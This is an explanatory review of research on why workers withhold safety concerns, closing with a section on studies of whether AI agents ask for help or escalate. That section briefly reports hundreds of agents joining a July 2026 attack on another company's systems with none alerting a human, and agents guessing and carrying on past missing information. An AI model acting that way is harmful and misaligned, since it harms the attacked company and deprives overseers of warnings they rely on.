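Workers fear damage to their reputations and relationships as well as formal punishment. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full time in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 11 feared damaging a relationship, and nine feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. The order means little, because the counts differ by at most three people and most interviewees gave more than one reason.

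Being labelled a troublemaker may harm an employee more than a formal penalty would. Milliken and colleagues theorise that once coworkers see an employee this way, they take even his questions in meetings as attempts to stir things up. They leave him out of discussions and stop cooperating, which harms his work and eventually his career. This can happen without anyone punishing him, so a policy against reprisal would do little to prevent it. The researchers call this part of their theory speculative, although one interviewee in finance described much the same sequence. The most common topics in the interviews were the competence of a colleague or boss, the way the organisation worked, and pay, rather than physical danger.

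Hospital staff describe similar fears. For *Trade-offs between voice and silence* (2014), Schwappach and Gehring interviewed 32 doctors and nurses from seven Swiss cancer units. A third feared negative consequences, mainly an emotional reaction, a reputation for being "difficult" or a damaged relationship. Thirteen said they would not raise concerns with particular colleagues they considered difficult. Nearly half said it mattered whether they could predict the other person's reaction. One nurse, who knew after years with the unit's oncologists how they would respond, found it hard to challenge doctors who came to the unit once a year.

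Carrillo, Serpa and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, gave 771 healthcare trainees, mostly in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, a fixed list of eight barriers to speaking up. The trainees rated how far each one applied, from "not at all" to "completely".

| Barrier to raising a concern | At least partially | Moderately or completely |
|---|---|---|
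| Fear of a negative reaction from professionals or teachers | 70% | 39% |
| Doubts about how best to say it | 76% | 33% |
| Unpredictable reaction of the manager | 69% | 32% |
| Patients present at the time | 70% | 31% |
| Possible harm to one's future at the centre | 66% | 30% |
| Lack of self-confidence | 60% | 24% |
| Lack of social and communication skills | 62% | 23% |
| Unclear whether the patient is at risk | 66% | 17% |

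Fear of a negative reaction ranks first on the stricter count, but doubt about how to raise the concern does on the looser one. When a report gives only a ranking of barriers, the order therefore depends on the cutoff its writers chose. The list also had no item for futility or for expecting somebody else to act, so neither could appear in the results.

Industrial workers in the RAD Group's survey also held back because they expected a defensive or angry reaction (24.6%, according to EHS Today). An employer's promise of no reprisal does not prevent colleagues from reacting this way.

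### Futility

In the same survey, 19.8% said that intervening would make no difference. Ten of the 40 employees in Milliken's study also thought speaking up was futile, and several of the Swiss cancer staff had given up on colleagues who kept breaking the same rules. One nurse said of one person, "you can say it over and over, and it doesn't change". NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* summarises a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one among healthcare workers, in which feeling powerless played a key role in people's silence.

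A survey from a strongly hierarchical setting also points to futility. Kim, Nishino and colleagues (2024), in *What inhibits “speaking up” for patient safety among healthcare workers?*, surveyed 474 staff at the largest hospital in the Malaysian state of Sarawak between November 2019 and February 2020. They used the questionnaire from the Swiss rehabilitation study without its section on barriers, so their results show which attitudes went along with silence, not the reasons people gave for it.

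Staff who were more resigned about speaking up had 4.74 times the odds of frequently withholding concerns, after adjustment for factors such as profession and rank. The difference in likelihood is smaller. If, for example, 36% of the less resigned staff frequently withheld concerns, this odds ratio would mean that about 73% of the more resigned staff did, or about twice the share.

The link may be partly due to the questionnaire's wording. In the Spanish version that Carrillo and colleagues used, one of the two resignation items is about frustration when nobody listens, but the other is about how challenging it is to bring concerns up with teachers and mentors. People who find it hard to raise concerns will naturally report that they withhold them. If the English version has similar items, some of the association in Malaysia reflects little more than this overlap between the questions.

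Psychological safety had a weaker link with silence. Staff who felt safer had 0.69 times the odds of frequently withholding concerns, with a margin of error from 0.47 to 1.01. Kim and colleagues did not count this as statistically significant, but the result is compatible with anything from a sizeable benefit to none, so it does not show that safety made no difference.

The evidence that hierarchy keeps workers quiet is also mixed. Staff with managerial functions had 2.7 times the odds of speaking up frequently, but they also reported noticing more concerns, so they had more to speak up about. The adjusted results showed no clear difference between ranks in withholding concerns. Managers were also more resigned than their subordinates, which would be surprising if low rank were the main cause of silence. Lower-ranking staff spoke up more often in studies from Austria and Switzerland, and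 Kim and colleagues suggest that authoritarian culture explains the difference. That is possible, but a study of one Malaysian hospital isn't enough to establish it.

### Doubt about one's own judgment

Rank also affects how much people trust their own judgment. The Swiss interviewees often mentioned hierarchy together with a gap in experience. When the other person knew much more, they wondered whether they had misread the situation. One resident compared challenging a senior colleague to stepping into shoes that might be too large. In Milliken's study, 13 of the 40 employees mentioned their own inexperience, short time in the job or low rank.

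Okuyama and colleagues' review found that clinicians hesitate when they feel poorly informed, and that the clarity of the situation is an important predictor of whether they speak up. The table above only partly supports this. Few trainees rated an unclear risk as a strong barrier, but two thirds said it held them back at least partially.

Doubt can also grow after a worker notices a problem. A nurse in the Swiss study saw doctors dress wounds with unsterile gloves, against what nurses learned in training. The nurse had never seen a wound get worse as a result and began to wonder what evidence supported the rule. That doubt may have been justified, but someone who reasons this way for long enough no longer has a concern to report, so a survey of withheld concerns won't count the case.

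Asking a question is less risky than making an accusation, and it lets the more experienced person explain. Some of the Swiss staff used questions, gestures and other signals to avoid accusing anyone, but their colleagues did not always understand what they meant.

### The belief that someone else will act

Residents in the Swiss study thought it was improper to challenge anyone above their direct supervisor, and expected the supervisor to do it. If the supervisor said nothing, residents found it almost impossible to speak up. This is understandable, but the supervisor may be waiting for the department head in the same way.

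A study in Okuyama's review raised the related worry that clinicians may rely on colleagues to catch their errors, and take less responsibility themselves, when team members all watch for each other's mistakes. The study had very few participants from each profession, including three physicians and one technician, and the reviewers called for more research.

Of the 34 employees in Milliken's study who had felt unable to raise an issue, 26 suggested that co-workers knew about it and were also uncomfortable raising it. This doesn't show that these employees kept quiet because they expected a colleague to speak, and the researchers' list of reasons has no such category. People may be unaware that the presence of others affects them, so experiments that vary the number of bystanders can test this explanation better than interviews.

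### Pressure to finish

Cancer staff in the Swiss study mentioned time in three ways. Some errors happened too fast to stop, some observers were too busy to start a discussion, and others didn't want to burden a colleague who was already under stress. A resident felt guilty about raising concerns in a short meeting. Lack of time explains silence at the moment of the error better than silence afterwards, but only a few staff went back to discuss an error that had happened too fast to prevent.

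The Malaysian survey indirectly supports this. Staff who spent at least 40 hours a week on patient care had about half the odds of speaking up frequently, compared with those who spent under 10. But they were not clearly more likely to withhold concerns, so they may have noticed fewer problems. Kim and colleagues suggest that fatigue makes it harder both to recognise a problem and to raise it.

Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, combined 84 studies with 34,975 participants and found that burnout was associated with more silence and less speaking up (a correlation of 0.36). Exhausted people may lack the energy to object, but keeping worries to oneself could also cause exhaustion.

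On building sites, the pressure may come from a supervisor who cares mostly about production. According to a commentary from IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, workers in this position may convince themselves that a hazard does not warrant a stop, or fear that the supervisor will later call the stop an overreaction. The commentary is a practitioner's opinion without data, but it is consistent with what the Richmond refinery workers described.

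### Not knowing that the right covers the case

A worker can know that a stop-work policy exists without knowing whether it applies in a particular case. IRMI's examples are an unsafe act by another company's employee and a task that the observer knows little about. Workers may also be unsure how serious a hazard must be before their supervisors would agree to a stop. One sample policy in the commentary covers any unsafe act or condition that "could result in an undesirable event". Read literally, this would cover much of the work on a building site, so it does little to help a hesitant worker decide when to stop work.

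This reason has the weakest evidence of the six. None of the surveys and interviews above addressed it directly, and the 97% of RAD Group respondents who knew of a stop-work policy were not asked what they thought it covered. Okuyama and colleagues cite a study in which nurses questioned doctors' practices only in certain circumstances, such as when hospital policy supported the nurse's position. This suggests that a rule about a specific case can help people speak up where a general invitation may not.

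The commentary also describes a meeting with a construction safety manager who credited a stop-work policy with better safety results at his firm. He could not recall anyone stopping work in about 10 years, though workers had told him about safety conversations with one another. Employees at such a firm have never seen anyone stop work, so they have no example of what the policy covers or how a supervisor responds.

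### How cancer staff weigh harm against cost

Several of Schwappach and Gehring's interviewees spoke, unprompted, in terms like trade-offs or calculations. Nearly all interviewees said they spoke up to protect a patient from harm, and about a third explained at length how the level of risk affected their decision. One resident would let a missed hand disinfection pass, but would say "Stop" to anyone who entered an isolation room without the right clothing. Another considered the patient's condition, because an infection is far more dangerous for someone with no white blood cells. Staff were more willing to speak up about medication errors than about hygiene.

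The workers weighed the harm that speaking up might prevent against the damage it was likely to do to themselves, their colleague and the patient. Twenty of the 32 said the main barrier was not wanting to expose or humiliate the colleague in front of others. More than a third worried that the patient would lose trust in the people treating them. A senior doctor thought that questioning the chief's authority in front of a patient would do considerably more harm than one missed disinfection.

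The doctor may be right about a single lapse. But suppose that one missed disinfection in 1,000 leads to a serious infection, and that a hospital has 5,000 missed disinfections a year (both numbers are invented). If staff judged each lapse separately, they would find the risk too small to mention every time, and five patients would become seriously ill. A reminder may also change what the doctor does with the next patient. None of the interviewees gave protecting future patients as a reason to speak up, so they were probably underestimating what speaking up could achieve.

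### The decision as a comparison

These accounts amount to a simple comparison. A person speaks up if

chance of being heeded × harm averted > expected personal cost

Workers weigh what speaking up is likely to achieve against the risk of reprisal, awkwardness, lost time and damaged relationships. A promise of no reprisal reduces only the first of these drawbacks, so workers who think speaking up is futile may still stay quiet.

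Two hypothetical nurses, Ana and Ben, notice the same error. Preventing the harm is worth 100 points to each of them. Both see a 20% chance of a reprisal that would make them lose 100 points, an expected loss of 20. They would lose another 10 to awkwardness and wasted time. The hospital then promises no reprisals, and both nurses fully believe it.

| | Ana (invented) | Ben (invented) |
|---|---|---|
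| Chance of being heeded | 25% | 5% |
| Chance × harm averted | 25 | 5 |
| Expected cost before the promise | 30 | 30 |
| Expected cost after the promise | 10 | 10 |
| Decision before the promise | Silent | Silent |
| Decision after the promise | Speaks up | Silent |

The promise works for Ana but not for Ben, who expects the surgeon to ignore him and so thinks speaking up isn't worth even 10 points of awkwardness. He would speak up if he thought his chance of being heeded was above 10%, or above 30% without the promise. A manager could raise his estimate by acting on concerns and letting staff see the result. If he thought he had no chance at all, no reduction in the drawbacks of speaking up could persuade him, since he would gain nothing by it.

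Ben would speak up even without the promise if the harm were ten times as great, because 5% of 1,000 is 50. This is consistent with how the Swiss staff stayed quiet about hygiene lapses but said they would step in at once over a wrong infusion.

### Emotion, habit and other people's interests

The comparison includes only what the speaker might lose, but some people keep quiet for someone else's sake. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, distinguish prosocial silence, which is meant to benefit others, from silence out of fear or resignation. Eight of Milliken's interviewees said that they did not want to upset or harm another person, and the Swiss staff who wouldn't embarrass a colleague in front of a patient had a similar motive. A promise of no reprisal doesn't help these people, because they aren't worried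 about themselves. Letting them raise the concern after the patient has left the room may be enough, provided the harm wouldn't happen before then.

Fear can distort how workers judge the risks of speaking up. Milliken and colleagues point to research in which frightened people more easily recall information that matches their fear, and so overestimate the chance of a bad outcome. A worker who once saw a boss shout at a colleague may remember that first and forget ten calmer conversations.

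Often people may not compare anything. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used four studies to examine what people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where such beliefs made employees reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company, and then used a survey to test how widely people hold them. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), on the blog From the pages, lists five of these unspoken rules:

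- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has negative consequences for you.

Workers can follow unwritten rules against speaking up without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". A Swiss resident similarly said of challenging the head of department that "it is just not done".

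Such rules could make a written right irrelevant even to people who know it well. According to *‘Be a Model, Not a Critic’*, a paper that draws on this work, employees typically decide by their own unspoken rules rather than by formal systems. A worker who believes that nobody should speak without solid data will wait for proof, even if the policy allows a stop on suspicion. People also pick up these rules at work. Some of Milliken's interviewees had learned to keep quiet from what happened to colleagues who spoke up, so the public humiliation of one worker can teach a whole department to stay silent.

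### Whether silence is the opposite of speaking up

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) argue in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* that speaking up and staying silent are separate behaviours with different causes, not two results of one decision, as the comparison treats them. Combining the results of 162 papers, they found a correlation of only −0.15 between the two. It would be close to −1 if people who spoke up more were always silent less. The belief that speaking up has an impact was more closely linked to speaking than to silence, while psychological safety was more closely linked to silence. They found similar results in a study that followed employees for six months.

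One explanation for why workers speak up or stay quiet is that one psychological system moves people towards rewards and another holds them back from threats. If this is right, a promise of no reprisal should mainly reduce silence, and evidence that managers act on concerns should mainly increase speaking up.

For any single concern, however, a person either raises it in time or doesn't. The correlation between speaking up and silence may be weak partly because people with more concerns tend to score higher on both, as in the Swiss rehabilitation clinics. In the survey by Carrillo and colleagues, trainees who noticed more problems were more likely both to speak up often and to withhold concerns often. A low correlation across people therefore can't show by itself that speaking up and silence come from two separate systems.

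The hospital surveys only partly fit the theory. As Sherf and colleagues would expect, psychological safety among the trainees was linked to less silence but not to more speaking. In both the trainee and Malaysian surveys, however, resignation was linked to more silence and had no clear link with speaking, although under the theory it should mainly reduce speaking. The resignation items about finding it hard to bring up concerns may partly explain this.

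### Explanations after the event

Workers may also misjudge or disguise their own reasons. Schwappach and Gehring warn that when clinicians describe a colleague's lapse as low-risk, they may be justifying their silence afterwards rather than reporting what they thought at the time. For example, a nurse who says nothing about a missed disinfection and then sees the patient recover could easily come to remember the risk as small.

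Some reasons are easier to admit than others. "I didn't want to humiliate her" sounds considerate and "it would have made no difference" puts the blame on someone else, but few people will tell an interviewer that they were afraid or didn't care enough. Interviews may therefore overstate the kinder motives and understate fear and indifference. The results also depend on how researchers classify the answers. When Milliken and colleagues compared their classifications of the interviews, they agreed least often on the reasons for silence (82.5%) and almost always on whether the person had ever been unable to speak up (99.7%).

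## Experiments on what makes people speak up

Experiments can test why people stay silent without relying on their own explanations. Researchers change one feature of a situation and compare how many people speak up. They have done this with written stories, simulated operations, a supposedly weak plank and telephone calls to real hospital wards. Encouragement from the person in charge seems to help, but a short training workshop made no clear difference in a randomised trial. No known experiment has tested the effect of a written right by itself.

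### Four errors in 32 versions

In the largest of these studies, *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, Schwappach and Gehring (2014) gave 1,013 Swiss oncology staff, mostly nurses, four short stories in which a colleague makes an error that someone must correct at once. Each story had eight versions, because three details could each take one of two forms. In the story about a missed hand disinfection, for example, the colleague was either a doctor or a nurse, other staff were present or not, and the patient was either paying attention or not. Each respondent received one randomly chosen version of each story and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to speak up, in words or gestures. The table shows the share who chose 5 or higher.

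| The colleague's error | Average of all versions | Lowest and highest version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor fails to check a prescription | 89% | 74% to 96% |
| Doctor or nurse forgets to disinfect their hands | 68% | 45% to 81% |
| Nurse breaks a safety rule when preparing medication | 90% | 82% to 94% |
| Doctor breaks a safety rule in a lumbar puncture | 79% | 59% to 92% |

Respondents were least willing to mention hand disinfection, which they also found the most uncomfortable to bring up. Perceived danger can't explain their reluctance, because they rated the four errors about equally dangerous, with averages between 5.6 and 5.8 out of 7.

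Some of the spread between versions is due to chance, because only about 127 people rated each. Even if the details made no difference, the highest and lowest of eight groups that size would typically differ by about 8 percentage points for medication preparation and 12 for hand disinfection. The actual differences were 12 and 36 points, so the details clearly mattered for hand disinfection but may have mattered little for medication.

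Respondents were less willing to correct a senior doctor than a junior one during a lumbar puncture, by a third of a point on the seven-point scale. They were also less willing to mention hand disinfection to a doctor than to a nurse, or in front of an attentive patient. Respondents were less inclined to raise the broken medication rule again if colleagues had already discussed it with no effect, which fits what workers say about speaking up being futile. But repetition made no clear difference in the lumbar puncture story, and whether the colleague had been careless didn't matter in either story that tested it.

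These effects look small beside the ranges in the table, partly because the calculation held constant how much harm, discomfort and difficulty each respondent saw in the situation. If a senior doctor makes a nurse uncomfortable and her discomfort keeps her quiet, part of the doctor's effect shows up as an effect of discomfort. Similarly, staff with managerial functions had 1.7 times the odds of saying they would speak up, but this difference disappeared after the adjustment. Schwappach and Gehring conclude that junior staff hold back because of the difficult emotions of speaking up, not because they are inherently hesitant. This is plausible, but a manager who says she would feel comfortable may be more used to correcting people.

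### Why people may promise more than they do

Respondents to a written story are told that something is wrong, have time to think and face no colleague who might take offence. They also know which answer makes them look good. Schwappach and Gehring acknowledge all this, but add that people tend to overestimate how strongly they will react to future events, so some may speak up more readily than they predict.

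In a 1966 experiment, nurses greatly overestimated their willingness to refuse an unsafe order. Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "Doctor Smith" telephone nurses on hospital wards and order an excessive dose of a drug called Astroten. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 nurses were about to give the drug when a hidden observer stopped them. Of 33 other nurses who were given the same situation in a questionnaire, 31 said they would not have obeyed.

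The questionnaire made the problem easier to see than it was on the ward. Ten of the nurses who obeyed had not noticed that the dose was too high, so they did not knowingly stay silent. The other 11 had noticed and went ahead. If the one nurse who objected had noticed too, only one in 12 of those who knew about the overdose refused. The experiment took place on real wards, which is rare in this field, but it covers just 22 nurses in a single unusual situation 60 years ago.

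Stated intentions also vary greatly between groups. Medical students in *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital* rated their likelihood of mentioning a missed hand disinfection at 2.3 out of 7. For a similar story, the average was 5.1 among the Swiss oncology staff and 5.4 among the trainees surveyed by Carrillo and colleagues. The stories were not identical, and the medical students expected to feel very uncomfortable (6.0 out of 7). These ratings are more useful for comparing situations within one study than for predicting how many people would speak up on a ward.

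### Permission, information and orders

The plank experiments measured what people did. *The sounds of safety silence* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) reports a larger version with 404 participants, nearly all students. A research assistant told some participants to feel free to express their opinions and assured them that doing so would not affect their £5 payment. The assistant told the others to keep their opinions to themselves and warned that sharing them might reduce the payment. The assistant then announced a plan to walk across a plank that could supposedly hold only 30 kg.

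This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing permission to speak with a promise of no reprisal. Of the 309 participants who were concerned about the plank, 155 (50%) spoke up. Noort and colleagues found almost the same share in the last of their 2019 experiments, where 26 of 51 concerned participants spoke up.

Encouragement had a modest effect. Noort and colleagues counted how often participants used words typical of people raising a concern. Encouraged participants used about four more of these words than discouraged ones, compared with an overall average of 17. But the word lists include everyday words such as "you", "to" and "so", and the count was almost perfectly correlated with the total number of words a person spoke (0.95). Encouraged participants talked more overall, which may partly explain the difference. Encouragement also made concerned participants more likely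 to object at the earliest stage, when the assistant first proposed the footbridge. This matters because early objections are the easiest to act on in a real job, though only 44 people spoke up that early.

The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the permission encouraged people to speak up or the threat to cut the payment discouraged them. The team also did not assign the two messages fully at random. *Sounds of silence* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021), a companion paper on the data, explains that the team alternated them in a fixed pattern across appointment times.

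Before the experiment, the team tested the same messages online on 237 people, who watched a video of the scene. Encouragement multiplied their odds of speaking up by about 25. This estimate is very imprecise (the data would fit anything from about 1.6 to nearly 400), and the two studies measured speaking up differently. Still, the contrast with the laboratory result suggests that studies of intention may exaggerate how much a change in conditions would help, as well as how many people would speak up.

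Noort and colleagues also tried to make participants more alert to danger by having some of them first explain what was hazardous about a photograph of a man crossing a busy street while on the phone. These participants had 1.8 times the odds of being concerned about the plank, but they were not clearly more likely to raise their concerns. Specific information worked better in the first of the 2019 experiments, which had 129 participants. When the instructions said that the plank could hold at most 45 kg, 40% of participants objected to someone sitting on it, compared with 20% when the instructions gave no limit, so most people who were told the limit still did not object.

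Nearly all the nurses in Hofling's experiment obeyed a doctor's telephone order to exceed a drug's permitted dose, even though rules against both telephone orders and exceeding the dose gave them grounds to refuse. Rank and Jacobson could not reproduce the result when they repeated the experiment in 1977. According to Simply Psychology, they thought their nurses could justify defying the doctor more easily because these nurses knew what an overdose of the drug would do.

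If this is right, knowing the likely harm did more to make the nurses object than having a rule against the order. But neither team randomly assigned nurses to orders for a familiar or an unfamiliar drug, and nurses' attitudes towards doctors may have changed in the 11 years between the studies. Neither team varied the rules, so the experiments can't show whether even fewer nurses would have objected without them.

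### Training people to speak up

Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, tested a 50-minute workshop on speaking up in a randomised trial in Boston. The participants were 71 fully qualified anaesthesiologists on a mandatory crisis management course. Thirty-five attended the workshop before a simulated operation, and the other 36 attended it afterwards. The simulation included one problem with a surgeon, one with a circulating nurse (who assists from outside the sterile area) and one with a fellow anaesthesiologist. Raemer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in speaking up between the groups in any of the three events, and concluded that the workshop alone was ineffective.

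That conclusion is a little too strong for a trial of this size. Suppose the outcome was simply whether a doctor spoke up, and half of the untrained doctors did. The trial would probably have detected a difference if 80% of the trained doctors spoke up, but would have missed it about three times in four if 65% did. The result still makes it unlikely that 50 minutes of training greatly changes how experienced doctors behave.

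In the discussions after the simulation, the obstacle the doctors mentioned most often was uncertainty about the problem. A workshop on how to phrase an objection does little for a doctor who is unsure whether there is a problem. The doctors also listed familiarity with the other person as both a main obstacle and a main help.

*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, which covers attempts to improve psychological safety and speaking up, compares the Boston trial with an earlier study by Pian-Smith and colleagues. Both taught anaesthesiologists techniques for speaking up and then tested them in simulations, but only Pian-Smith's participants improved. They may have been looking for something to challenge, because the researchers had told them they would get opportunities to practise speaking up, a warning that staff on a ward don't get.

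In both studies, participants were less likely to speak up to the circulating nurse than to the others. This fits poorly with the idea that people mainly fear those above them. The review suggests that the doctors didn't appreciate the nurse's role. The problem involving the nurse may also have seemed less urgent, since each person in the simulation presented a different problem.

None of this evidence shows that gains in a simulator carry over to the care of real patients. The two anaesthesiology studies observed behaviour only in simulations, and other training studies rely on self-reports. *Speak Up! Simulation Workshop*, for example, describes training for junior doctors on how to respond to insulting or prejudiced remarks. It reports that 42 of 80 survey respondents rated themselves more likely to speak up than before, and none less likely. But 71 of the 151 trainees did not answer the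 survey, and those who did could easily guess what the organisers hoped to hear.

*Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* describes a study in real operating rooms, a setting closer to ordinary work, where surgical teams introduced structured briefings during operations. Scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating staff then found it easier to speak up than before, while residents had found it easy all along. Anaesthesia and circulating staff found it harder during difficult operations, when a missed warning could matter most. The study measured how easy speaking up felt, and compared two periods without a separate control group. All the averages were already high, between 5.8 and 6.3 out of 7.

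I know of no industrial equivalent here.

### How the listener behaves

Besides training people to speak up, researchers have varied the behaviour of the person in charge. Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, taught 55 medical students two basic steps of keyhole surgery, burning and then cutting. The students then assisted a senior surgeon who made a mistake during a simulated operation. The surgeon had been encouraging towards 28 of them, chosen at random, and discouraging towards the other 27. The encouraged students were more likely to speak up.

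The students were beginners who had just met the surgeon, so the trial can't show how long the effect would last in a team whose members know one another. Like the plank experiment, it compared encouragement with active discouragement, which exaggerates what a hospital could gain by making an ordinary surgeon more welcoming. Noort and colleagues also point out that the researchers did not check whether the students were concerned. Some who said nothing may have missed the mistake, perhaps because a discouraging surgeon made them nervous.

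The listener's attitude had no clear effect in the second of the 2019 plank experiments, in which the research assistant signalled to some participants that he or she would respond badly to an objection. With only 69 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The signal also may not have worried participants much, because a research assistant has much less power over a stranger than a surgeon has over a medical student.

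### Who else is present and what they know

Some versions of the oncology stories placed several other staff in the room, which partly tests whether people leave it to others to speak. The presence of other staff made respondents less willing to question a senior doctor's prescription, by 0.37 points out of 7, but did not affect whether they would mention a missed hand disinfection.

The lower figure for the prescription could mean that respondents left the matter to others, or equally that they did not want to embarrass a senior doctor or themselves in front of an audience. Schwappach and Gehring favour the second explanation, which fits what cancer staff say in interviews. An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to keep the audience the same and change only how many of its members had seen the error.

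In the last of the 2019 plank experiments, some participants had reason to think that the assistant was unaware of the plank's weight limit, and others did not. This made no significant difference to whether they spoke up, although the sample was again small, at 75. Concerned participants who spoke up were more likely than concerned participants who stayed silent to think that they knew more than the assistant, but this is only a correlation, and participants reported the belief afterwards.

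### The missing trial of a written right

No known experiment has randomly given some workers a written right to speak up or stop a job, withheld it from others and measured how often each group acted on a concern. The effect of the written right alone is therefore unmeasured. Experiments in which a surgeon or research assistant encourages people to speak up are a poor substitute, because the encouragement comes moments beforehand from the person they would have to challenge. A policy usually comes from someone far away, and workers may have read it years ago.

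The closest thing to such a trial involved medical emergency teams, which hospital staff can call when a patient's condition meets certain written criteria. According to *Rapid response systems*, the teams were created because nurses recorded signs that a patient was getting worse but had no power to act on them, and concerns took hours or even days to pass up through the ranks. A hospital in Sydney set up the first team in 1989.

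In a later trial called MERIT, researchers randomly chose which of 23 Australian hospitals would introduce such teams and calling criteria. The hospitals that introduced them were not clearly better than the others at preventing unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care. According to *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, staff referred about 90% of the patients who met the criteria to intensive care teams, in hospitals with and without the new system. This suggests that staff were already referring most of these patients through ordinary routes, so the new channel could add little.

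MERIT can't isolate the effect of a right to call for help, because the hospitals received the criteria, the teams and staff education together. It also lacks a count of patients who met the criteria but came to no serious harm, so it can't show how often staff could have called a team and didn't.

Longer preparation may lead staff to use such a channel more. Staff in the MERIT hospitals made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions after four months of preparation. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients at a hospital that had prepared for 12 months, and suggests that the longer preparation may explain the difference. But that hospital counted only patients who had undergone major surgery, who are more likely than the average patient to deteriorate, so its staff may just have had more reason to call.

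## Whether AI agents use the escalation channels they are given

Researchers could easily run the trial that is missing from the human research on AI agents, because they can give the same agent the same task hundreds of times, with and without a channel for raising a problem. The main tests from 2026 instead measure whether an agent asks a person for help when it lacks information. In those tests, agents often failed to ask when they needed to, and often asked about things that didn't matter. Claude Code, a coding agent in everyday use, stops to ask more often as tasks get harder. But when hundreds of agents joined an attack on another company's systems in July 2026, investigators found none that had alerted a human.

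### Asking for missing information

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (April 2026) tests agents on tasks they can't finish without help. The researchers took tasks from two existing tests, one on software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) and one on database questions (BIRD), and removed necessary information, made requests ambiguous or added contradictions. People checked that each of these "blockers" was realistic. The agents could call a tool named ask_human().

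With complete information, the models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to judge for themselves when to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

The agents' use rate (the share of noticed problems that they raise) could be a good deal higher than their pass rates of 4% to 24%, because an agent passes a task only if it resolves every blocker in it. Suppose a task has three blockers and an agent has a 40% chance of asking about each. If these decisions are independent, the agent will resolve all three in about 6% of attempts, and with three attempts per task it will pass at least once on about 18% of tasks.

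It could also be higher because some agents never noticed the blocker, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish them from agents that noticed it, guessed and carried on.

On the other hand, including ask_human() in an agent's list of tools is a hint that the agent may need it. Agents may ask even less in ordinary work, where nobody has pointed out the channel.

Few of the reasons workers give for silence could explain these results, because the agent has no job to lose and no colleague to humiliate. More likely, it overlooks the missing information or is confident that it can guess it. Training that rewards only finished tasks could also teach an agent to continue rather than escalate.

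Further training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. The HiL-Bench researchers rewarded a model with 32 billion parameters for a high "Ask-F1" score, and it became better at deciding when it needed help. An F1 score combines precision, here the share of an agent's questions that concern a real blocker, with recall, the share of blockers it asks about:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

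An agent that asks 50 questions to cover three blockers has perfect recall but a precision of 6%, so it scores 0.11. One that asks two questions, both about real blockers, scores 0.80 despite missing the third. The score penalises overuse because, as the researchers point out, a person who has to answer 50 questions might as well do the job themselves.

*From Questions to Decisions* (November 2026) gives a clearer picture of overuse. Four leading models had to draw up plans, such as driver schedules or nurse assignments, from requests that left out important facts. The 43 tasks also involved decoys, which were similarly worded facts that didn't affect the best plan. A model that asks good questions should uncover most of the facts that matter and few of the decoys. These models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the decoys.

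The models' first plans were unworkable on 5% to 28% of the tasks when the models had all the facts from the start, and on 58% to 98% when facts were missing.

The people who answered were part of the problem. The researchers recorded 79 sessions with 19 participants. After an incorrect plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a simulated user's replies. The researchers then adjusted the simulated user to reply more like a person.

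An agent can therefore ask a question and still not get the answer. If agents asked about 80% of the facts that mattered, and people left out 43% of the answers, the agents would learn about 46% of those facts, which is within the observed range. This is only an illustration, because the 43% applies to replies after a wrong plan. Still, tests with a very helpful simulated user probably overstate what an agent gains by asking.

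### How unsure a model has to be

An agent can also hand over a whole decision. This is worthwhile when the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of involving someone else:

chance of being wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of escalating

If a mistake would cost £100 and a human review costs £20, the agent should hand over any case in which its chance of being right is below 80%.

*Act or Escalate?* (April 2026) examined various models' default thresholds for escalating. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two small models from the same family, differed by 38 percentage points. The 9-billion- and 397-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 differed by 25 points. Neither size nor design was enough to predict a model's threshold.

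A gap of 38 points can have large practical effects. Suppose an employer gives two models the same written permission to escalate. One hands over every case in which it is less than 90% confident, while the other does so only below 52%. If their confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the first will hand over 80% of its cases and the second 4%.

The models also misestimated their own accuracy, sometimes in opposite directions for the smaller and larger versions of the same model. A model that estimates its accuracy at 90% when it is really 70% will keep cases that it should hand over under the 80% rule.

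The researchers could correct much of this. Models came close to the best possible decisions when they could reason at length and the prompt stated the costs of mistakes and of escalating. Training on examples improved their decisions further, and the improvement carried over to other subjects and costs. But these were all yes-or-no predictions, which are much simpler than deciding halfway through a long job whether something has gone wrong.

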